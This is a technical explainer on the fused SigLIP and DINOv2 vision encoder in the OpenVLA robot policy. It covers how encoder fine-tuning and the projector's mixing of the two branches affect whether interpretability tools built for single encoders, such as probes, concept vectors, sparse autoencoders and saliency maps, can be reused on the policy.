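# Fused vision encoders in robot policies and the reuse of interpretability tools built for single encoders

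## What a fused vision encoder is and what the interpretability tools assume

A fused vision encoder combines the features of two or more separately pretrained image encoders. An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers, also called features) for another network to use. Fused encoders occur in vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, and in some robot policies that developers build from those models. Such a policy, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. OpenVLA, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters and public weights, has a fused encoder with two branches. One branch, SigLIP, learned to match images with text, and the other, DINOv2, learned from images alone.

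Interpretability research studies what information such vectors contain and what a network does with it. Most of the tools for vision models come from work on one encoder at a time, usually CLIP or a related model. They rely on several assumptions that don't need stating for a single encoder because they hold automatically, but that may not hold inside a fused robot policy.

### From an image to patch tokens

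SigLIP and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) set out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. With 14-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. A learned linear map turns the 588 raw pixel values of each patch (14 × 14 pixels × 3 colour values) into a vector of fixed length. The network then adds a learned position embedding to that vector, because the vector would otherwise not include the patch's location in the image.

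The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies self-attention, which adds a weighted mix of information from all the other vectors to each patch's vector, and then applies a small network to each vector separately. The output is one vector per patch, called a patch token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

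Each patch token corresponds to one position in the image, but because self-attention spans the whole image, the token can contain information from anywhere in it. The token for a patch on a robot's gripper may well contain information about a cup ten patches away. The bright squares in a heat map drawn over the patch grid therefore may not show where the evidence was.

### Contrastive and self-supervised training

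CLIP made contrastive training on captions popular. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model learns to match each image with its caption, not to predict the caption's words. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

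SigLIP keeps this scheme and changes the loss. In CLIP the true caption competes against all the other captions in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treat every image-text combination as its own yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i \sum_j \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i \cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector for text $j$, both scaled to length 1. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scale $t$ and the offset $b$ are learned, starting at 10 and −10. With these values, image and text vectors at right angles to each other have a match probability of about 0.00005. This low starting probability is sensible because nearly all combinations in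 a batch are mismatches.

$x_i$ is one vector for the whole image. The 256 patch tokens influence the loss only through this vector, and no term in the loss compares a single patch with a word.

DINOv2 has no text encoder at all. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images with a pair of networks, a student and a teacher, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. One objective works on the whole image: student and teacher receive different crops of the same picture, and the student's class token has to yield the same scores as the teacher's. Another works on patches. The training code hides some patches from the student only, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's scores for exactly those patches. So DINOv2's patch tokens, unlike SigLIP's, have a training signal of their own. (The smaller DINOv2 models,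 including the size that OpenVLA uses, are distilled from the largest one, meaning that they learned to imitate it.)

Oquab and colleagues leave text out because a caption only approximates what is in a picture, so an encoder that learns from captions may miss pixel-level detail. For example, the caption "A robot arm next to a mug" fits many different arrangements of arm and mug.

### One camera image through OpenVLA

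The OpenVLA policy takes an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and a camera image, such as one showing a gripper closed around the cup. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the policy, describes the basic design. Hong and Ren (2026) later wrote out the computation with the size of every array in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*. The model code on Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models, settles some points that the OpenVLA paper leaves open.

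The policy receives two copies of the camera image, each preprocessed for its own encoder. The configuration file of a third-party checkpoint of the same type, also on Hugging Face, lists the encoders as the large DINOv2 model with four register tokens (spare tokens that belong to no patch) and the "So400M" SigLIP model. Both take images of 224 by 224 pixels and divide them into 14-pixel patches, so patch 100 in one branch covers the same part of the scene as patch 100 in the other.

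DINOv2 outputs a vector of 1024 numbers for each of the 256 patches, and SigLIP one of 1152. The code takes these vectors from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, and it takes patch tokens only. The place from which somebody reads features, down to the layer and the kind of token, is called the tap point here, and for OpenVLA this is it. The policy then joins the two vectors for each patch end to end into one vector of 2176 numbers. This is channel concatenation. It keeps the number of tokens at 256 and makes each one longer. (Some other fused models use token interleaving, where the language model receives each branch's patch tokens as separate tokens in alternation.)

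The projector, a small network, then maps each 2176-number vector into the language model's 4096-dimensional input space. *OpenVLA* describes a projector with two layers, but the code on Hugging Face has three when the encoder is fused. They map 2176 numbers to 8704, then to 4096, then to 4096 again, with a nonlinear function after the first and second layers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) also describes three layers. Hooks that select a projector layer by number depend on the layer order in the code.

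The language model is Llama 2 7B. Its input is a start-of-text marker, then the 256 projected patches, then the rest of the instruction prompt. It produces seven action tokens in sequence, each depending on those before it. Three are for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins. For each dimension of the action, the developers evenly divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements would not widen the bins. Llama's vocabulary had no room for 256 extra tokens, so they overwrote the 256 least used ones. A fixed decoding step turns the seven bins back into seven numbers, and the robot moves. The cycle then repeats with a new image, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

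The original OpenVLA receives only one camera image and the instruction, with no earlier frames and no readings from the gripper's sensors. So if its behaviour depends on whether the cup is in the gripper, that information has to come from SigLIP, DINOv2 or both, and reach the language model through the 256 patch tokens.

### Why designers use two encoders

The usual explanation for fusing the two encoders is that DINOv2 supplies spatial detail and SigLIP supplies meaning. It goes back to *Prismatic VLMs*, which describes the vision-language model that OpenVLA is built on. In that paper, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) found that fusing the encoders improved their models' scores, and wrote that they "believe" DINOv2 adds low-level spatial properties to the higher-level semantic ones from contrastive encoders. *OpenVLA* applies the same explanation to robots. When its policy beats one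 built on LLaVA, another vision-language model, it attributes the result to improved spatial reasoning from the fused encoder. But LLaVA and Prismatic also differ in their language model and training recipe, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement.

The training objectives make this division of labour plausible but don't establish it. Oquab and colleagues report that DINOv2 surpasses OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on most of their image-level and pixel-level benchmarks, so DINOv2's features evidently carry a good deal of information about what things are. Further training on robot data may also change both encoders. One can test whether the division holds in OpenVLA by removing each encoder's features and measuring the robot's errors. If it does, removing SigLIP's features should make the robot reach for the wrong object, while removing DINOv2's should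 make it reach for the right object and miss.

### Four kinds of tool, applied to a held cup

"The gripper is holding the cup" is a useful test concept because it combines an object that captions name easily (the cup) with a geometric relation (the contact). A frame in which the cup stands just behind the gripper contains the same objects without the contact.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For the held cup, a researcher collects frames, labels them as holding or not holding, and takes a vector $x$ from each frame, such as the average of SigLIP's 256 patch tokens. Training finds weights $w$ and an offset $c$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot x + c)$ is close to 1 for the holding frames and close to 0 for the others. If the probe does well on frames it was not trained on, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the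 information, but the policy may not use it.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average vector of the not-holding frames from the average vector of the holding frames. A new frame's score is then how far its vector points in that direction. With a contrastive encoder, researchers can do without labelled frames by putting the sentence "a gripper holding a cup" through the text encoder and using the resulting vector as the direction. Text-based concept probes of this kind descend from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, in which Radford and colleagues used the text encoder to generate a linear classifier's weights from the class names.

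A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no concept in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$x \approx b_0 + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

The directions $d_k$ form its dictionary, and for any one image nearly all of the strengths $f_k$ are zero. Researchers name each entry by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. A dictionary for robot frames might contain an entry that is active exactly when the gripper holds the cup. It might equally contain one entry for cups and another for closed grippers, but no entry for the relation between them.

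Finally, a saliency map shows how much each image region mattered to an output or a feature. Many methods use gradients to compute how much a small change at each patch would affect the output. For the held cup, the output might be the probe's score or the probability of the action token that keeps the gripper closed, and the map would ideally highlight the fingers and the rim of the cup. Some of these methods are made for one encoder family. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), for example, uses gradients to explain CLIP.

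### What a single-encoder tool takes for granted

A researcher can reuse an interpretability method, for example by training a new probe on OpenVLA's own features. This requires labelled robot frames but assumes little. A researcher can also take a probe, concept vector or dictionary already fitted on the public SigLIP or CLIP and apply it to the policy unchanged. The fitted values are meaningful there only if four conditions hold.

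The policy's encoder must have the same weights as the encoder the tool was built for, and OpenVLA does not strictly meet this requirement. Karamcheti and colleagues kept both encoders frozen because training them further made their vision-language models worse, especially on tasks with fine spatial detail. The OpenVLA paper reports the opposite for robots and calls fine-tuning the vision encoder crucial for good performance. It suggests that the pretrained features lack the spatial detail needed for precise control. OpenVLA's SigLIP branch therefore started from the public SigLIP weights and was trained for 27 passes over the robot data. The weights may have changed a little or a lot, and a tool built for the public SigLIP is more likely to work if they changed only a little.

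Many CLIP tools also assume a different tap point from OpenVLA's. They start from the final image vector, after pooling and projection, whereas OpenVLA takes patch tokens from the second-to-last layer and never computes a final image vector. The choice of layer matters because layers do different things. *ViT-Split* (2025) builds on the observation that in several large vision models, including DINOv2, the earlier layers extract low-level features and the later ones adapt to a task. An SAE dictionary trained on layer 12 therefore can't be assumed to be valid at layer 23, even in the same encoder with the same weights.

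A finished tool also needs a vector space with the same axes as the one it was trained on. A probe's weights $w$ depend on the coordinates of that space, which are partly arbitrary. If every feature vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next linear layer undoes it, the network's output stays the same, but the probe now needs the weights $A^{-\top}w$ instead of $w$. There is no reason to expect two separately trained encoders to share axes, and here the vectors also differ in size. A SigLIP probe has 1152 weights, while DINOv2's vectors have 1024 entries, the concatenated vectors 2176 and the projected vectors 4096.

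A tool may still be usable when the axes don't match, because a translation between them may exist. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* examines this for encoders on their own, without a robot. It connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, among CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and trains only a light layer in between. Using a tool without training such a layer relies on the axes already matching.

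The fourth condition applies only to text-based tools, which need features aligned with a text encoder. DINOv2 was trained without a text encoder, and OpenVLA omits SigLIP's, passing the instruction to Llama 2 instead. SigLIP's text encoder is available in the public release, but it is paired there with the image encoder from before robot training. SigLIP's loss also aligned text with one vector per image, whereas OpenVLA uses patch tokens from an earlier layer. Even that alignment is imperfect. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP, like CLIP, has a modality gap, which means that image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the shared space.

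Saliency methods avoid some of this because they usually have no learned parameters of their own and can be rerun on the policy. Those that explain how well an image matches a sentence still need a match score to explain. OpenVLA outputs only seven action tokens and no such score, so anyone applying these methods to it has to choose a different quantity to explain.

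## Checking which encoders a policy contains and whether they still match the public versions

Papers on robot policies often describe the vision encoder in a sentence or two, so checking it against the public version usually means reading the released code and configuration files as well. The check comes down to five questions:

1. Which encoders does the policy have, and in which exact variant?
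2. What image size do they take, and how does the preprocessing fit a rectangular camera image into it?
3. Which means and standard deviations normalise the pixel values for each encoder?
4. At which layer does the policy read the features, and does it take patch tokens or one pooled vector?
5. Which stages of training, if any, changed the encoder's weights?

### The checklist applied to OpenVLA

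OpenVLA's model card identifies the DINOv2 branch only as ViT-L/14, but two public DINOv2 models match that description. Their weights differ, and only one has register tokens, as OpenVLA's branch does. Anyone who compares OpenVLA's branch with the model without registers will find large differences and may mistake them for the effect of robot training.

The safest way to identify the encoders is by their names in timm, the library the code uses to build both. A Hugging Face user has uploaded OpenVLA's two branches as separate encoders, with names that include the timm identifiers `vit_large_patch14_reg4_dinov2` and `vit_so400m_patch14_siglip_224`. OpenVLA's own code calls the DINOv2 branch `featurizer` and the SigLIP branch `fused_featurizer`. The second name is misleading, because that module contains only SigLIP.

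The encoders take square input, but camera images are rarely square. One fine-tuned OpenVLA checkpoint on Hugging Face loads the official image processor, and its configuration file specifies a plain resize, which squeezes the whole image into the square. A third-party model on Hugging Face with the same preprocessing class uses letterboxing instead, which keeps the proportions and fills the rest with grey. For a 640 by 480 camera image, letterboxing produces two rows of grey patches at the top and two at the bottom, or 64 of the 256 patches. A cup would have a different shape than after a plain resize and might lie in different patches.

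Normalisation subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models that includes its own version of OpenVLA, describes the policy's image input as six channels. The first three hold the colours normalised for DINOv2, and the other three hold the same colours normalised for SigLIP. The configuration file gives DINOv2 means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For SigLIP, every mean and standard deviation is 0.5. Pixel values between 0 and 1 therefore range from −1 to 1 for SigLIP and from about −2.1 to 2.6 for DINOv2. Swapping the two copies causes no error message, because they have the same shape, but DINOv2 would receive an image with less than half the usual contrast.

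The tap point is the encoder's second-to-last layer, which is layer 23 of 24 in DINOv2 and layer 26 of 27 in SigLIP (22 and 25 in the code, where numbering starts at zero). The features are extracted without the encoder's final normalisation layer, which many published DINOv2 features include, so a probe trained on the right layer may still have been fitted to values on a different scale. The released code of another policy, VLA-Adapter, on Hugging Face has the same tap point, so the convention seems to come with the Prismatic code.

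The official model code on Hugging Face accepts only four versions of timm, between 0.9.10 and 0.9.16, and stops with an error for any other. It makes sense to load the public encoder with the version the policy uses, so that a change in the library isn't mistaken for a change in the weights.

### Encoders and training status across policies

The fifth question is easy to get wrong because "frozen" usually refers to one stage of training. For example, *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) combines a policy with a model that predicts future observations. It uses OpenVLA and π0-FAST (one of Physical Intelligence's π0 policies) as base policies because robot training had updated their vision encoders, and then freezes the vision encoder during its own training. With OpenVLA as the base, the encoder is therefore frozen at OpenVLA's weights, not those of the public versions.

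An encoder can also change before any robot training. SmolVLA, a small policy, keeps its vision encoder frozen while it learns from robot data, but *Towards VLA-Dreamer* points out that the encoders in such policies were already trained on visual question answering as part of the vision-language model. The right reference for SmolVLA is therefore the encoder in its vision-language model, which may differ from the public SigLIP.

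Developers disagree about whether to freeze a policy's vision encoders during training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the whole vision encoder of its policy, VLAct, during robot pre-training, on the grounds that robot data is visually narrow and could overwrite more general features. Other designs combine frozen and trained encoders. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) adds a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, to an existing policy. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) give a policy one frozen and one trainable image encoder. They apply this design to OpenVLA and π0, and call the results OpenVLA⁺ and π0⁺.

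| Vision encoders | Policies | What robot training does to them |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and DINOv2 | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, GraspVLA | OpenVLA trains both; OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA's weights |
| SigLIP and DINOv2 | OpenVLA⁺ | Trains one, keeps the other frozen |
| SigLIP alone | π0-FAST, π0.5, SmolVLA | π0-FAST trains it; SmolVLA keeps it frozen |
| SigLIP and a copy of it | π0⁺ | Trains one copy, keeps the other frozen |
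| Encoder of a vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL | VLAct | Keeps it frozen |
| Encoder of an existing policy, and V-JEPA 2 | JEPA-VLA | Keeps V-JEPA 2 frozen |

One policy may freeze an encoder that another fine-tunes, so knowing an encoder's name isn't enough to tell whether a public tool fits it. V-JEPA 2 also poses a problem for tools built on single images because it takes a short clip as input. The number of vectors it outputs depends on the clip's length as well as the image size, and a vector needn't correspond to one square of one camera image.

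### Why Prismatic freezes its encoders and OpenVLA trains them

A public probe shows that the weights of Prismatic's frozen encoders match the public versions, while those of OpenVLA's encoders have changed. Each team had experimental reasons for freezing or fine-tuning its encoders, but the main experiment behind each choice did not use the fused encoder.

Karamcheti and colleagues ran their test on a reproduction of LLaVA v1.5, a vision-language model with a single CLIP encoder. Training that encoder along with the rest of the model made the results significantly worse (p = 0.00381). They suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that training the model to generate text may not encourage the encoder to learn fine visual detail.

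The evidence for training the encoder comes from robot trials in appendix D.3 of *OpenVLA*. The developers used two Prismatic models, one with a SigLIP encoder and the other the LLaVA reproduction. They trained each on BridgeData V2, a set of robot demonstrations, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable. Policies with a trained encoder succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 46.7% for those with a frozen encoder.

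Policies with fine-tuned vision encoders succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, compared with 28 of 60 for those with frozen encoders. Most of the gap comes from the LLaVA reproduction, where successes rose from 5 to 18 out of 20, while with SigLIP they rose from 23 to 30 out of 40. The developers stopped some tests of the frozen LLaVA policy early because it almost never succeeded. These tests are not in the totals, so the full gap for that policy may be larger.

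*OpenVLA* reports one comparison with the fused encoder, from a later stage, when the developers adapted the finished policy to a new robot arm. Full fine-tuning reached 69.7%, and fine-tuning with the vision encoder frozen reached 47.0%, each with a standard error of about 7 points. This suggests that even an encoder already trained on robot data benefits from adapting to a new setup. An OpenVLA checkpoint that somebody else has fine-tuned may therefore have different encoder weights from the original, so each one needs its own check.

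### How training changes the DINOv2 branch

We can't tell how much the features changed just from knowing that training altered the weights. *VEGA* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on one branch of a fused policy. It compares three encoders on images of robot scenes: the original DINOv2, the DINOv2 branch of OpenVLA, and DINOv2-FiT3D, which other researchers fine-tuned from DINOv2 so that its features agree across different views of the same three-dimensional scene.

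For each image they sorted the patch features into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. They then measured how well the clusters from two encoders agree, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The unadjusted index, $R$, is the share of all pairs of patches that both clusterings treat alike, by putting the two patches either together or apart. With 256 patches there are 32,640 pairs. Since some agreement arises by chance, the adjusted version subtracts the expected amount:

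$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}$$

A value of 1 means identical clusters, and a value near 0 means no more agreement than chance. OpenVLA's branch and DINOv2-FiT3D agreed more with each other than either did with the original DINOv2. Wang and colleagues conclude that robot training alone moves the branch towards features with a clearer spatial layout. In coloured maps of the features, OpenVLA's branch also looks more like DINOv2-FiT3D than like the DINOv2 it started from.

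This is good evidence that the branch's features changed, but it is little help in judging whether a public probe still works. K-means depends only on the distances between vectors. If training had rotated the whole feature space, the distances and clusters would stay the same, but a probe with fixed weights would fail. The clusters could also change a good deal without affecting a particular probe. K-means can give somewhat different clusters on two runs over the same features, so the ARI between repeated runs on one encoder would be a useful baseline. The comparison covers only DINOv2, so SigLIP may have changed more or less.

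Grover and colleagues fitted linear probes to the vision features of OpenVLA and π0 from before and after robot training. The probes classified the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. After ordinary robot training, the classes were harder to separate and the probes did worse. A rotation of the feature space can't explain the drop, because each probe was fitted and tested on the same version of the features, so some information about object classes had become harder to read out linearly. For OpenVLA, this measurement treats the vision encoder as a whole, so it can't show which branch lost the information.

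Both results may be right, because training on robot data could make the layout of a scene clearer while blurring distinctions between classes that the robot never needs. For the held cup, a probe for contact between gripper and cup would then work better, but a probe for telling a cup from a bowl would work worse. Nobody seems to have tested this on the same branch with the same images.

### Policies that keep one encoder frozen

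The design by Grover and colleagues tries to keep the old features available while the policy learns new ones. It joins the outputs of a frozen and a trainable encoder for the camera image $o_t$:

$$z_t = [\,\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o_t) \,\|\, \phi_{\text{train}}(o_t)\,]$$

If the base policy has one encoder, as π0 does, the method copies it and freezes one copy. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so the method freezes one and trains the other. The paper doesn't specify whether the frozen one is SigLIP or DINOv2, but comparing the weights with the public versions would show which it is.

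In SimplerEnv, a simulator for robot policies, this change raised OpenVLA's average success from 35.03% to 55.55% over four tasks with 300 episodes each. Success at closing a drawer rose most, from 26.70% to 59.20%, while success at moving one object near another rose only from 60.03% to 63.75%. Every model in this comparison started from the vision-language model and learned from one robot dataset, so the 35.03% isn't the score of the released OpenVLA.

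The benefit of freezing one encoder depends on how else the policy is trained. Grover and colleagues also wrote actions as ordinary digits and mixed image-and-text data into the training. With both changes, freezing one encoder raised the average only from 78.17% to 78.46%. Freezing helped a little more (from 73.1% to 76.6%) when the simulator varied backgrounds, lighting and camera positions.

Keeping a frozen branch helps interpretability regardless of the success rate. In OpenVLA⁺, the frozen branch comes from Prismatic, which never changed the public encoder, so a tool built for that encoder fits the branch if the tap point and preprocessing also match. In π0⁺, the frozen copy comes from PaliGemma, the vision-language model under π0, so the tool has to fit PaliGemma's encoder. A probe on the frozen branch can show that information about the cup is available to the policy, but the policy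 may still get that information from the trained branch.

### FiLM makes visual features depend on the instruction

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA to produce several actions at once and called the result OpenVLA-OFT. On ALOHA, a robot with two arms and several cameras, its actions sometimes depended on accidental patterns in the images instead of the instruction. They therefore added FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which feeds the instruction into the vision encoder, and called this variant OpenVLA-OFT+. They used FiLM only in their ALOHA experiments.

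FiLM averages the word vectors of the instruction and turns the result into a scaling vector $\gamma$ and a shifting vector $\beta$. These change the visual features $F$ as follows, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each have one entry for each dimension of a patch's features, and every patch receives the same change. This happens in each layer of the vision transformer, between self-attention and the small network that follows it. Each layer has its own learned way to compute the two vectors.

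In the original OpenVLA, the same camera image always gives the same visual features. In OpenVLA-OFT+, the features of an image with a held cup can differ between "put the cup on the plate" and "fold the towel". If FiLM acted only at the tap point, its effect on a public probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$ would be easy to write down:

$$w\cdot\hat F + c = \sum_i w_i(1+\gamma_i)F_i + w\cdot\beta + c$$

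If FiLM were applied only after the last layer, the instruction would rescale each of the probe's weights and shift its offset, and one could correct for both. But with FiLM in every layer, later layers process features that the instruction has already changed, and a single correction at the end cannot undo this.

Wang and colleagues build on OpenVLA-OFT with FiLM switched on, but they bypass FiLM when they extract DINOv2 features for their own training method. Doing the same for a probe would give it features that are not influenced by language. However, the language model does not receive these features, so the probe might find a concept that is weaker or absent in the features the policy uses.

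### Testing each branch for drift

A drift test compares a policy's encoder with its public counterpart. In a fused policy it should run on each branch separately, because the joined vector can hide a change in one of them. Suppose SigLIP's vectors are ten times as long as DINOv2's and haven't changed, while every DINOv2 vector has turned by 90 degrees. The cosine similarity between the old and new joined vectors is still 100/101, or about 0.99.

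The cheapest step is to compare the weights, layer by layer:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert W_\ell^{\text{policy}} - W_\ell^{\text{public}}\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell^{\text{public}}\rVert}$$

For a branch that stayed frozen throughout, $r_\ell$ is zero in every layer. A few details can produce false alarms:

- Many checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format whose rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. The public weights need the same rounding before the comparison.
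- OpenVLA's code renames some of DINOv2's parameters from `gamma` to `scale_factor`, so a script that matches weights by name will miss them. vLLM's loader reverses the renaming and can serve as a model.
- timm sets up the public DINOv2 for images of 518 pixels. Loading it with an image size of 224 makes timm resize the position embeddings to the 16 by 16 grid that OpenVLA uses.

If the weights differ, the researcher can compare features by running the same robot frames through the policy's branch and the public encoder, with the same preprocessing, and reading the features from the same point in each. The researcher then computes the cosine similarity for each patch. Subtracting the public encoder's average feature vector from both sets before this step helps, because a few entries that are large in every image can otherwise keep the similarity high even if the rest have changed.

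The Prismatic model that OpenVLA started from, which Karamcheti and colleagues published as `prism-dinosiglip-224px`, can serve as a control for this comparison. Its encoders stayed frozen during training, so its features should match the public encoders' almost exactly. If they don't, the comparison probably uses the wrong variant, normalisation or layer, and any drift measured in OpenVLA would be unreliable too.

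The final step uses the tool itself, because overall drift is only a rough guide to whether a given probe still works. Let $x$ be the feature vector that the held-cup probe reads from one frame. Before the sigmoid, robot training changes the probe's score by

$$w\cdot(x^{\text{policy}} - x^{\text{public}})$$

Only drift along $w$ affects the probe, and even a small change in that direction can reverse its answers. The researcher should compare the size of this change with the gap between the average scores of holding and not-holding frames. If the change is about the same for all frames, a new offset $c$ will repair the probe. If it varies between frames by as much as the gap, the probe needs new weights. For an SAE dictionary, the corresponding measure is how much worse it reconstructs the policy's features than the public encoder's.

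With OpenVLA-OFT+, each frame should also be run through the policy with several instructions, because a probe that passes with "put the cup on the plate" may still fail with "fold the towel".

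## Where features stay separable under channel concatenation and token interleaving

A probe that passes the drift test reads one branch correctly, but OpenVLA's language model receives the SigLIP and DINOv2 features only after they have been combined. Past a certain point in that process, there is no exact way to tell how much of a vector came from each encoder. That point depends on how the model fuses its encoders, and it can be derived from the model's equations without an experiment.

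Features can be "separable" in a stronger or a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, each branch has its own vector entries or its own tokens, so a tool can read one branch and ignore the other, as tools built for a single encoder require. In the weaker sense, a vector is the sum of a part that depends only on DINOv2, a part that depends only on SigLIP, and a constant. One can still calculate each branch's contribution, but no entry belongs to only one branch.

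### Channel concatenation

Let $d$ be the DINOv2 vector for one patch (1024 numbers) and $s$ the SigLIP vector (1152 numbers). The projector's first layer multiplies the joined vector by a matrix $W$ with 8704 rows and 2176 columns, then adds a bias $b$. The first 1024 columns, $W_D$, only ever multiply DINOv2's numbers, and the other 1152, $W_S$, only SigLIP's. The output of the layer is therefore

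$$h = W_D\,d + W_S\,s + b$$

Every entry of $h$ mixes the branches, but their contributions add exactly. The bias belongs to neither.

This also splits the score of any linear probe or concept vector that somebody fits to $h$. For a direction $v$,

$$v\cdot h = (W_D^\top v)\cdot d + (W_S^\top v)\cdot s + v\cdot b$$

If a probe for a held cup scores a frame at 2.1, that score might split into 1.6 from DINOv2, 0.7 from SigLIP and −0.2 from the bias. These numbers describe the probe, but the policy may rely on the branches in different proportions. If both branches carry the same information, the split also depends on how training divided the probe's weight between them.

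In the released code this layer is called `fc1`. DINOv2's columns come first, the same order Hong and Ren use for the joined vector. If someone assumes SigLIP comes first and cuts the matrix after column 1152, the code will raise no error, but the first block will contain all of DINOv2's columns plus 128 of SigLIP's.

After `fc1` comes GELU, a nonlinear function that multiplies each number $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. GELU acts on the sum of the two contributions, so the effect of one branch now depends on the other. The size of this dependence is the interaction:

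$$I(d,s) = f(d,s) - f(d,0) - f(0,s) + f(0,0)$$

$f$ is the part of the network under study. If $f is only the first layer, the terms cancel and $I$ is zero. If $I$ is zero for all inputs, $f$ is the sum of a DINOv2 part, a SigLIP part and a constant.

Take one of the 8704 units, with a contribution of −1 from DINOv2, 1.5 from SigLIP, and no bias. Jointly they give GELU(0.5) = 0.346. Separately, DINOv2 gives −0.159 and SigLIP 1.400, which add up to 1.241. The interaction is 0.346 − 1.241, or about −0.895, which is larger than the joint output itself. Other values give very different results:

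| DINOv2's contribution | SigLIP's contribution | Bias | Joint output | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.346 | −0.895 |
| −3 | 4 | 0 | 0.841 | −3.154 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7.000 | 0.004 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.499 | 0.041 |

The interaction is large where one branch pushes a unit above zero and the other pushes it below. It nearly disappears where both branches push strongly in the same direction, or where the bias keeps the unit well above zero.

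Interaction can also be useful to the policy. Suppose a unit has a bias of −1.5, SigLIP contributes 1 when there is a cup, and DINOv2 contributes 1 when the gripper touches something. The output is 0.346 with both present, −0.154 with only one, and −0.100 with neither. It is positive only when cup and contact occur together, which is close to the concept "the gripper is holding the cup". If OpenVLA has units like this, a search through the separate branches won't find them.

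The disagreement over whether the projector has two layers or three doesn't affect any of this, because the first GELU comes directly after `fc1` in both versions. The third layer adds another GELU, where the branches can interact again. *OpenVLA* describes two layers, and *ROCKET* (2026), a paper on making VLAs more spatially aware, repeats that description. It may have come from the single-encoder models, which do have two-layer projectors in the released code.

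To measure how much the branches interact in practice, a researcher can run the projector on $(d,s)$, $(d,0)$, $(0,s)$ and $(0,0)$ for many patches and compare the size of the interaction term $I$ with the size of $f(d,s) - f(0,0)$. If the ratio is small, the projector is almost additive, and each branch's contribution can be traced to the language model's input with little error. Neither encoder would normally output a zero vector, so replacing the zeros with each branch's average vector keeps the inputs closer to what the projector saw in training. The two references can give different results. The model code has an option that returns the projector's output, but that output comes after both GELUs, so reading the exact contributions requires a hook on `fc1`.

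Since GELU$(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, one can also divide its output exactly by holding $\Phi(x)$ at its joint value and multiplying each encoder's contribution by it. In the unit with contributions of −1 and 1.5, the factor is 0.691, which gives −0.691 for DINOv2 and 1.037 for SigLIP, for a total of 0.346. But DINOv2's share then also depends on SigLIP's features, because they can change the factor.

### What stays apart and what a different projector would change

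The projector mixes features from the two branches but, as Karamcheti and colleagues describe the design, maps each patch into the language model's space individually. The projected token for patch 100 therefore depends only on that patch's two feature vectors, though each vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

Camera views stay separate in the same way in OpenVLA-OFT, from Kim and colleagues, which can take input from several cameras. For each view, it computes 256 vectors that join SigLIP and DINOv2 features. It applies the same projector to all the vectors and places the resulting tokens one after another. The language model therefore receives the views in separate tokens, but each token already combines features from both encoders.

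FiLM, which scales and shifts features according to the instruction, doesn't mix the branches either. OpenVLA-OFT+ (Kim et al.) applies it to both encoders, but neither encoder's features influence the other's, so for any one instruction their contributions to $h$ still add.

A layer normalisation between the joined vector and `fc1` would break this separability. It divides all 2176 numbers by a common scale, so larger SigLIP features would shrink DINOv2's contribution. OpenVLA has no such step, but it is worth checking for one in other policies.

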